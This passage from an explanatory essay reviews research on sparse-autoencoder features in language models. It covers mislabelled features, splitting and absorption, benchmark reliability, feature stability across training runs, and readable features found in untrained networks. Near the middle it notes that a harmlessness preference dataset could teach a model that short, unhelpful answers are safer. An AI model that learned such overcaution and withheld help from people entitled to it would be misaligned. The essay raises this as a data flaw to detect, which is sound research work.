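Grindrod uses the dictionary for Anthropic's one-layer model to give an example of a label that doesn't fit the activations. The example is a line from near the beginning of *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". At "growing", only four features are active enough to matter. The strongest, at 45% of its maximum, fires for forms of "grow", and another fires for verbs ending in "-ing".

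Feature 3663 is the weakest of the four, at 8% of its maximum. Its automatic label describes physical actions and states that involve force or effort, which doesn't fit growing grim well. The texts that activate it most strongly include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". Grindrod concludes that the feature responds to verbs that take a body part and that the label is somewhat inaccurate.

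The new description fits the sentence better, since the narrator grows grim about the mouth. But the model processes text from left to right, so the feature's activation at "growing" can't be a response to "mouth", which comes later. The feature might reflect a prediction that a body part will follow, or the match might be a coincidence. Someone could test this with sentences that begin the same way but continue differently, and with others whose earlier words make a body part more or less likely.

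A person had also labeled the features, and those labels sometimes describe different things from the automatic ones. For feature 3962, both labels could be right. The person wrote "Words predicting me/myself/I ?", which is about the feature's effect on the next word, while the automatic label mostly lists the kinds of words that activate the feature, such as first-person pronouns and adverbs of time.

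### Splitting one feature into many

As a dictionary grows, one feature may split into several narrower ones. The dictionary for the one-layer model had hundreds of features for "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics texts. Researchers may want this level of detail, but it makes a whole concept harder to find or remove, because they have to find all the features it has split into.

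For example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler's list of labels for SmolLM2 describes at least six features in nearly the same way, as responding to decorative symbols, such as arrows and bullets, that mark menus and lists. The features may respond to slightly different symbols, or the labels may be too coarse to tell them apart. Either way, someone searching for "list markers" won't know which feature to use.

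Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether feature splitting stops as the dictionary grows. They trained small networks with 64 neurons on three simple logic tasks, so that only a limited number of features could be meaningful, and tried dictionaries from half to sixteen times the size of the layer. The number of features they measured levelled off with an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, but kept growing with the dictionary when the penalty was 0.01. Some splitting therefore comes from the training settings rather than the model.

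### A mammal feature that misses pigs

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. It occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". If the dictionary has a separate feature for each, both would normally be active for every pig. The L1 penalty is lower if the pig feature also includes the mammal part of the activation and the mammal feature stays off.

The four-feature dictionary above behaves this way. Suppose the layer's first number represents "mammal" and its second number sets pigs apart from other mammals. A dog then has the activation (3, 0, 1), which gives 2.8 for feature 1. A pig has the activation (3, 4, 1), which gives 0 for feature 1 and 4.8 for feature 4. Someone who looked at dogs, cows and horses would label feature 1 "mammal" and would not expect it to be 0 for pigs.

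The gaps can be much less logical. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5% (the percentages are illustrative). The standard label test can overlook this problem because it uses texts in which the feature fires and random texts, few of which will contain one of the missed words. The label "starts with S" would therefore get a high score, but a monitor that relied on it would miss those words.

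When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. The small increase makes sense because the first part of a Matryoshka dictionary has to reconstruct activations for pigs without help from the later, specialized features. Allowing more active features per token also reduced absorption, but left more features to read for each token.

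### What the features leave out

The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, and no feature describes the difference. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. The rebuilt vectors captured 94–95% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-160M, a small model, but only 75–76% in the larger Gemma-2-2B. As with PCA, even a small share of the variance can strongly affect the next layer's output.

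Many researchers therefore put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure how much its predictions suffer. The usual score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the rebuilt vector, and $H_0$ is its loss when the vector is all zeros. Suppose these losses are 2.0, 2.3 and 12.0. The score is (2.3 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0) = 0.97, which sounds nearly perfect, even though the prediction loss has risen by 15%. The score is so high because deleting a whole layer's activations does enormous damage, and almost anything looks good in comparison.

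Part of the dictionary may also go unused. In Bhalla and colleagues' BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, 34% of the features never fired on the test data, compared with 24% in their Matryoshka version.

### Concepts that need more than one feature

A feature is a single number along a single direction, but some concepts may need more than one number. For example, a model might arrange the seven days of the week as points on a circle, where each position takes two numbers to specify, and compute "two days later" by moving two steps around it. An autoencoder might learn a separate feature for each day. Even if all seven features had accurate labels, the labels would not describe the circle that the model uses for the calculation.

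*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compares classifiers that detect a known concept from one feature with classifiers that use five, all from a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about 65,000 features. On the five datasets that SAEBench originally used, accuracy was 72% with the best single feature and 85% with five. On a newer collection of 113 datasets, it rose from 76% to 80%. These results show that a single feature often misses part of a concept. The gap doesn't measure how many concepts really have several dimensions, because splitting and absorption would also produce it.

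### What SAEBench measures

Researchers have no list of the model's true features to check against, so for years they mostly compared autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations at a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues created SAEBench to test more of the qualities researchers want in an autoencoder. It covers loss recovered, the label score, absorption and classifiers built from a few features, and adds four tests in which the researchers change the features.

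One test, RAVEL, checks whether editing features can change one fact without affecting related ones. For instance, researchers transfer feature values from the token "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check whether the model still says that people in Paris speak French. The unlearning test suppresses features related to biology and measures whether the model gets worse at biology questions but not at others.

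In spurious correlation removal, researchers start with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one that has learned to identify a profession partly from gender. They remove the features most related to gender and measure how much better the classifier recognizes the profession. In targeted probe perturbation, they train a classifier for each of several categories, remove the features that matter most to one category, and check whether only that category's classifier gets worse.

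Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders, mostly on Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, classifiers, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation), even though they were worse than TopK and BatchTopK at rebuilding activations. So an autoencoder that rebuilds activations better doesn't necessarily separate concepts better. Their benchmark mainly compares autoencoders with one another, and on several tasks other methods beat every autoencoder.

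Chanin, one of SAEBench's co-authors, later audited six of its tests, including the new version with 113 datasets. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation did badly. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With 50 removed, the same autoencoder averaged 0.094 over repeated runs of targeted probe perturbation, but two autoencoders' scores would need to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

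Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so that metrics could be checked directly against the right answers. Spurious correlation removal became less reliable as more features were removed, and eventually worse autoencoders scored higher on it. RAVEL and the label score couldn't be checked this way because both need real language.

Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka leads are therefore unreliable. Its results on RAVEL and the classifiers still stand, as does its advantage on absorption, which Chanin didn't audit. I think Matryoshka autoencoders probably separate concepts better, but the evidence is weaker than a lead on five of eight measures suggests.

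Smaller improvements are much harder to establish. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the versions, and four of those measured only how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. On several other measures, a different version scored best with each seed. If a paper reports a slightly better design after one run on these tests, the difference may be due to chance.

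### Counting the features in Pythia-70M

Splitting and unused features make the size of a dictionary a poor guide to how many features a model has. Bereska and colleagues propose a count that gives less weight to features that rarely fire or fire only weakly. They add up each feature's activation over many tokens and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share $p_i$. The effective number of features is

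$$F = e^{H}, \quad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $H$ is the same entropy as for attention weights. Four features with equal shares have an effective number of 4. If their shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.21 and the effective number is 3.4.

In the layer 1 MLP of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 21,000 features were active at least sometimes, but the effective number was only 5,600. Elsewhere the paper gives a peak of 10,000 for the same layer, about 20 times its number of neurons, so the exact figure is uncertain. Overall, the effective number was highest for the MLPs, lower for the residual stream, and lowest for the attention outputs.

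Bereska and colleagues interpret the effective number as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference. In toy networks where the true amount of superposition was known, the effective number correlated with it at 0.94. But they warn that the absolute number changes with the size of the dictionary. It is safer to compare layers measured with similar dictionaries than to say that this layer has 5,600 features.

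The count measures activity over a large sample of text, not the number of features in use on one token. It is also designed to give little weight to rare features, which is sensible for measuring capacity but less so for finding rare, dangerous behaviour.

### Features that last longer than a token

Even a list of 20 features is hard to follow if it changes completely at every word. Ordinary autoencoders process each token separately, and many of their features represent details such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a text's topic should stay fairly constant from one token to the next, while its grammar changes quickly. Their temporal autoencoder uses this difference to separate topic from grammar.

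It reserves 20% of the dictionary for high-level features. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, these have to rebuild the activation by themselves before the other 80% add detail. An extra term in the loss then compares each token's high-level features with those of the previous token and with those of tokens from other texts. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.9 with the previous token and 0.2 with a token from the only other text in the batch. The loss for this comparison is

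$$-\ln \frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9} + e^{0.2}} = 0.40$$

If the features were the same for every token in every text, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The comparison with other texts therefore prevents the features from staying constant simply by containing no information.

A test on Gemma-2-2B measured each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation itself. The average was 0.10 for the temporal autoencoder's high-level features and 0.15 for the corresponding part of a Matryoshka dictionary. But over the whole dictionary, the temporal autoencoder scored 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. The method seems mainly to sort the longer-lasting information into one part of the dictionary, which still helps a reader who only wants to know the topic. It rebuilt activations about as well as the alternatives, and classifiers built on its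 features were better at identifying a text's subject.

The researchers also joined unrelated texts, including a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and part of the *Bhagavad Gita*. Different temporal features became active as the subject changed, including one for worship and spiritual practices during the *Gita*. The strongest Matryoshka features fluctuated from word to word and didn't distinguish the three texts.

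In another spliced example, some features stayed active after their text had ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may still retain the earlier context. But the training also rewards features for staying similar from one token to the next, so the autoencoder might be causing some of the persistence. Removing those features after the change of subject would help to settle this, because the model's predictions should change only if the model still uses the earlier context.

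Longer-lasting features also helped the researchers examine a dataset of human preferences used to train models to be harmless. They compared feature activations in the responses that people had chosen and rejected. The temporal autoencoder's features showed that the rejected responses contained more text about crime and violence, as expected, but also more formal language and quotations. This led them to notice that the rejected responses were longer, often because the chosen alternative was a single irrelevant sentence. A model trained on these data could learn that short, unhelpful answers are safer. The Matryoshka features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses were about topics such as bicycle parts and data management, which did not help reveal the problem.

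## Whether the same features return when the autoencoder is trained again

Conclusions like the one about short, unhelpful answers depend on which features a dictionary contains. If a second training run on the same activations with a different random seed produces no feature for quotations, a researcher can't tell whether the first run found something in the language model or just one of many ways to divide up its activations.

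### Matching the features of two runs

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,004 in another. To pair them up, researchers compare the features' decoder directions by cosine similarity. These are the cosines for two invented dictionaries, A and B, with three features each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
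| A3 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The simplest method matches each feature in A to its closest counterpart in B. It matches A1 to B2, and both A2 and A3 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.08.

The same two dictionaries can score differently depending on the method. Researchers often count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. By that rule, all three features returned (100%) under the first method, but only two (67%) under the Hungarian algorithm, because it pairs A3 with B3, whose cosine is only 0.30. Averaging the one-to-one cosines instead of applying a threshold gives 0.69.

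In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically around 0.035 in absolute value, so unrelated directions almost never reach 0.7 by chance. But a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of 46 degrees, at which projecting one direction onto the other keeps only 49% of its squared length.

### A 30% overlap and a score of 0.80

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this test. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs chose the same counterpart and both cosines were at least 0.7. For an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%. When they trained nine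 dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some of these orphan features were readable. One fired for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in a test of how well the label predicts where the feature fires. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired for characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A single run can therefore miss readable features that another run would find.

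In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging score of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M. The score is the average cosine similarity of features matched one-to-one, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the features returned. If a third of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest were just below 0.7, the average would be about 0.80, but only a third would pass the 0.7 threshold.

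The metric doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In a breakdown of one pair of runs, 83% of the matched features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.58. Given the average, at least about half of these features must have passed 0.7. Song and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass than one that compares both encoder and decoder directions.

Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries, with 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. For each design, Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so their result shows what careful tuning can achieve on a small model. The 30% overlap comes from a dictionary eight times as large, on a model with about fifty times as many parameters.

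Architecture also affects stability, but the two groups disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues ranked TopK and BatchTopK above the standard ReLU design. This may be because Song and colleagues averaged over every feature, including the many rarely active ones in their ReLU dictionaries, which matched poorly. The choice of TopK can't explain the gap, because TopK should have lowered the score by Paulo and Belrose's measure.

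### Which features return

Two or three runs can show how much dictionaries differ, but they give only a rough idea of whether a particular feature is reliable. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. A feature with counterparts in 76 of them has a reappearance rate of 0.80.

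On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the runs, but few features were near that average. Roughly half returned in at least 95% of the runs, and 8–10% returned in at most 5%. The researchers call the first group stable and the second unstable.

Unstable and stable features have quite different labels. A typical unstable feature fires for "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a typical stable one for the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups from the labels alone with 88% accuracy, although the test set had only 100 labels.

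Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of switching off random stable features with that of switching off four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable features because these fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and the factor of four more than makes up for this 2.4-fold difference. Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions when it continued from them. So the features that change between runs also contribute less, at least on ordinary text.

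### Two bases for one plane

An unstable feature could be noise, but it could also describe something real that another run describes differently. Suppose two features in the first run point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the second run, the corresponding features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). An activation at (3, 1) gets these values:

| Run | First feature | Second feature | Rebuilt activation |
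|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Second | 2.83 | 1.41 | (3, 1) |

Both runs rebuild this point perfectly, and they can rebuild every other point in the plane if the features can also take negative values. The plane is stable across the two runs, but its axes turn by 45 degrees, so someone labeling the features would give them different labels in each run.

In this example every feature has a counterpart with a cosine of 0.71, so all of them would just pass the threshold. With more dimensions, every feature can fail it. In four dimensions, one run could use the four coordinate axes and another could use (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. These are also perpendicular and cover the same space, but every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so the reappearance rate would be zero.

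Sparsity should often determine which axes an autoencoder learns. In the plane example, the point (3, 0) needs one active feature in the first run and two in the second. If most points lie near the first run's axes, training for sparsity favors those axes. This preference is weaker in a TopK autoencoder that allows more active features than it needs, because activating a second feature adds no penalty. This may be why the share of unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries rose from 5% with 32 active features per token to 12% with 80.

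They tested the idea on the real dictionaries by finding the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features. These directions captured another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own directions did. However, the subspace's effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives less weight to minor ones, was about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's stream. Even an arbitrary subspace that large would capture around 60% of a random vector's squared length. The leading directions also carried over, which is stronger evidence because a few directions would overlap very little by chance.

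Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 100 known features. Eighty could point anywhere in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run but recovered the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, even though they still captured much of the plane. This shows that crowding many features into few dimensions is enough to make them unstable, though the researchers acknowledge it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

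### What more data can and can't fix

Longer training makes features more stable, but reconstruction quality is a misleading measure of how much training is enough for stability. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a Qwen3-8B dictionary trained on a hundredth of the data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference dictionary, which was trained on 500 million tokens.

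The individual features took much longer to settle. This table compares Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with their own 500-million-token references, and a strict match has to pass Paulo and Belrose's test:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart on both sides | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

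At 5 million tokens, a feature's encoder and decoder usually match the same counterpart in the reference dictionary, but the directions are far apart, with an average decoder cosine of only 0.45. Agreement on the counterpart can therefore be a poor sign that the two features mean the same thing. In one weakly aligned pair, the 5-million-token feature fired for the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its counterpart fired for mathematical formatting and code.

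Even the strict percentages may overstate how often features return. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782, for example). With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated weights, so they probably used the same seed. The table would then show how much the features depend on the amount of data, but not how much they vary with the seed.

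Training on more data also helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell early on and then levelled off at around 8%.

A theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* helps to explain why. It considers one autoencoder trained on all the data and another trained on a fixed, randomly chosen fraction. As the total amount of data grows, their features become identical, apart from their order, under four conditions:

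- Both runs use the same design and minimize the same loss.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible activations.
- Training comes close to the best solution for its sample.
- All the best solutions contain the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and are clearly separated from every alternative.

The last condition is called identifiability. In the plane example, if both sets of axes give the same loss, they are equally good solutions with different features. More data would help each run get closer to one of them, but it would not make the runs converge on the same one.

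### When only one short list fits

Older research on sparse dictionaries gives a condition that would rule out some of these ties. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition for $k$ active features if no two different lists of at most $k$ features rebuild the same vector. The four-feature dictionary that illustrated encoding and absorption, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), fails this condition for $k = 2$. The vector (3, 4, 0) is exactly 5 times the fourth direction, and also exactly 3 times the first plus 4 times the second.

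*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the condition in terms of the spark, the size of the smallest group of features in which one is a weighted sum of the others. The spark must be greater than $2k$, where $k$ is the number of active features. Here features 1, 2 and 4 form the smallest such group, so the spark is 3. With two active features, it would have to be greater than 4.

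Song and colleagues prove that TopK autoencoders with no reconstruction error learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features, if they also satisfy this condition and the data contain enough different combinations of features. Real dictionaries leave some error, and nobody can check whether the data contain all the necessary combinations. The researchers therefore treat their score of 0.80 as evidence of approximate consistency and don't claim that the theorem guarantees it.

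Two autoencoders with the same dictionary can still activate different features for the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that some dictionaries allow this even when both encoders rebuild the data equally well. In the four-feature example, one encoder could activate feature 4 for the input (3, 4, 0) while the other activates features 1 and 2. Comparing the decoder directions would give a perfect score and miss this disagreement.

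They define an autoencoder as identifiable only if both the dictionary and the feature values agree between runs, up to order and sign. To get closer to this, they want features that occur together to be nearly perpendicular. More exactly, for any set of values $z$ on the features active in a pair of typical inputs, the rebuilt vector $Dz$ should have about the same length as $z$:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

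With a small $\delta$, two different short lists can't produce nearly the same vector. The four-feature dictionary badly violates this condition if features 1, 2 and 4 can all appear across the two inputs. The values 3, 4 and −5 on those features add up to the zero vector, although $\|z\|^2$ is 50. Nelson and colleagues also allow negative feature values, so a dictionary needs only one feature for a direction and its opposite. They report better stability and lower reconstruction error than standard TopK autoencoders.

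### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of autoencoders to check one dictionary takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to use measurements of a single run to predict which features would return in other runs. They trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features returned in both other runs when 64 could be active per token. When 256 could be active, only 3% returned, and most features were hardly ever active.

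In the 64-feature setting, a classifier with six simple inputs separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single input was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowding alone scored 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often a feature fires.

Features in crowded regions were more likely to return. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place the axes. A feature there could also pass the cosine test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they compared when the matched features fired. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation. For most stable features, then, a cosine above 0.7 seems to indicate the same feature and not just a similar direction.

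The AUROC is somewhat inflated because it excludes the doubtful cases, features that returned in only one of the other two runs. The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, but rescaling the inputs with GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised the score to 0.77. A classifier fitted to dictionaries early in training also did poorly on later ones. Someone could use the method to screen a published dictionary, but only after checking it on similar dictionaries.

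### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to get more stable features is to choose a different design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 features:

| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 72% | 2.8% |
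| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features. The ReLU design nearly eliminates unstable features but leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. JumpReLU looks like a reasonable compromise because it removes about two-thirds of the unstable features and increases the unexplained variance by less than one percentage point.

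Archetypal autoencoders restrict where features can point. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of cluster centres that summarize them. With centres at (4, 0) and (0, 2) and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the direction is (3, 0.5). Since the weights are positive and add up to 1, a feature can't drift into a region with no data. A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. On image models, it rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder and was much more stable.

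In those image experiments, ordinary autoencoders scored only about 0.4 to 0.5 on an average cosine similarity like the one in Song and colleagues' study. But the method may not transfer well to language. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and couldn't get competitive reconstruction, although they don't report a full comparison. If two runs use the same cluster centres, some of their agreement comes from sharing them.

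*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, the strictly shared portion of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the dictionary died. With 40 active features per token, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. If 35% of those were shared, that is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 before. The number of reproducible features therefore perhaps doubled, a much smaller gain than the rise in the shared portion.

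Without the penalty, Jedryszek and Crook's autoencoder was also unusually unstable. Lim and colleagues, who compared only decoder directions, found 64% of features stable at the same layer of the same model. By that looser test, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalized features matched. The dictionaries differed in size and probably in training time. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, and they didn't compare their penalized autoencoder with an ordinary one of about 1,700 features.

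They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalized dictionary because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower it to 8.0% and remove most of the advantage.

Pooling features from several training runs keeps the dictionary at full size. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They then trained the new dictionary briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as the original and had far fewer unstable features. Its average label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and classifiers built on its best single features improved from 66% to 67%. Scores fell slightly on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but Chanin's audit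 found both tests unreliable.

Pooling looks like the best of these remedies for text if there is enough compute to train several autoencoders. Some of the selected features became less stable again during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Because the method relies on the other runs, the result doesn't show that a single run could reach the same stability without a drawback.

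### Stable features that mislead

A feature that returns in every run can still have the wrong label. For example, the training loss rewards absorption whatever the random seed, so a "mammal" feature could fail to activate on pigs in every run.

A stable feature may also have no effect on what the language model does, because an ordinary autoencoder is trained to rebuild activations without any information about how later layers use them. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off features and showed that stable ones matter more as a group, but a claim about one feature needs its own ablation. Song and colleagues likewise warn that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness.

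Discarding every unstable feature risks losing the rare ones, which are the least likely to return. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, the features that fired least often, up to about twice per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for those that fired most often. A researcher looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour might therefore do better to keep an unstable feature and test it directly.

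## Readable features found in untrained networks

A feature can have an accurate label and reappear in every training run without reflecting anything the language model has learned. Text itself has regularities, and an autoencoder might pick these up from any network that processes text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues checked for this by applying the whole method to a network that had learned nothing.

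### Five versions of each model

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions:

| Version | Layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
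| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

In the two randomized versions, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. The fully randomized model gives "vegetables" the same meaningless vector every time the word appears, whereas the noise control gives it a different vector each time.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and used the label to predict whether the feature fired on those tokens. The label score is the AUROC of these predictions.

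### Similar scores, different features

Label scores were similar for the trained and random networks at every model size, while the noise control scored about as well as guessing. The paper plots the averages without listing them, but an appendix gives the scores of 16 features from each of four versions of Pythia-6.9B. Their averages are:

| Version | Label score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
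| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Fully randomized | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With only 16 features each, the difference between 0.85 and 0.87 means nothing, but the gap to the noise control is clear.

Many of the random networks' features have simple, accurate labels. One feature in the fully randomized model fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.96. Other labels look wrong but still score well. A feature labeled as polite expressions of gratitude scores 0.95, although in all its printed examples it fires on "cou", as in "couple" and the French "parcourez". The appendix may have paired some labels with the wrong texts. Otherwise, the judge must have answered correctly without using the label, perhaps by noticing that the same letters were marked repeatedly. In that case, the test would favour any feature tied to a single token.

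The usual measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Loss recovered can't be compared, because a random network predicts text very badly whether or not an autoencoder rebuilds its activations. More training data and different dictionary sizes didn't change the overall results. Even a dictionary only twice as wide as the residual stream, with four active features per token, had similar label scores, although it rebuilt activations clearly worse.

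Token entropy did differ between the trained and randomized networks. It measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens in its strongest examples, and it is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token. The difference comes from the later layers. Among the 16 trained features, the average is 0.09 in layers 0 to 8 and 0.47 in layers 12 to 28. In the fully randomized model, it stays at about 0.1 in all layers.

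High entropy alone doesn't indicate quality, since the noise control has the highest entropy. Heap and colleagues found that only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had labels that predicted well when they fired. One feature in layer 20 fires on parts of surnames, such as those of Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie, with an entropy of 0.64 and a label score of 0.90. In the random networks, labels generally got worse as features fired on more tokens.

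### Why random layers produce readable features

The paper offers two explanations. One is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose that a short list of active features $z$ produces the input $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The list $z$ stays the same, and only the directions change. For example, if "small" has the vector (1, 0) and "tasks" has (0, 1), a random matrix might map them to (0.3, −1.2) and (0.8, 0.5). An autoencoder can still learn one feature for each word. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, but in a small example the structure remained after those were applied too.

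The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and plain Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. Before this step, autoencoders needed far fewer active features to rebuild the sparse data than to rebuild the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, so the network had made the noise look sparse. Real word vectors also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through a random network.

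Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more, but preservation is probably more important for the label scores. Structure that a network creates out of noise can help an autoencoder rebuild activations, but there is no reason for it to correspond to words. In the noise control, labels failed once tokens no longer had consistent vectors, which fits this view. However, the control used trained layers, so it isn't a clean test.

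### What the result rules out

A high average label score can't establish that features reflect learned computation if an untrained network is about as likely to produce one as a trained network. The features of trained models may still be meaningful, and the revised paper says that autoencoders may capture information in trained models that random models lack. The surname feature is a plausible example, and other evidence, such as an ablation, could support it.

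### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

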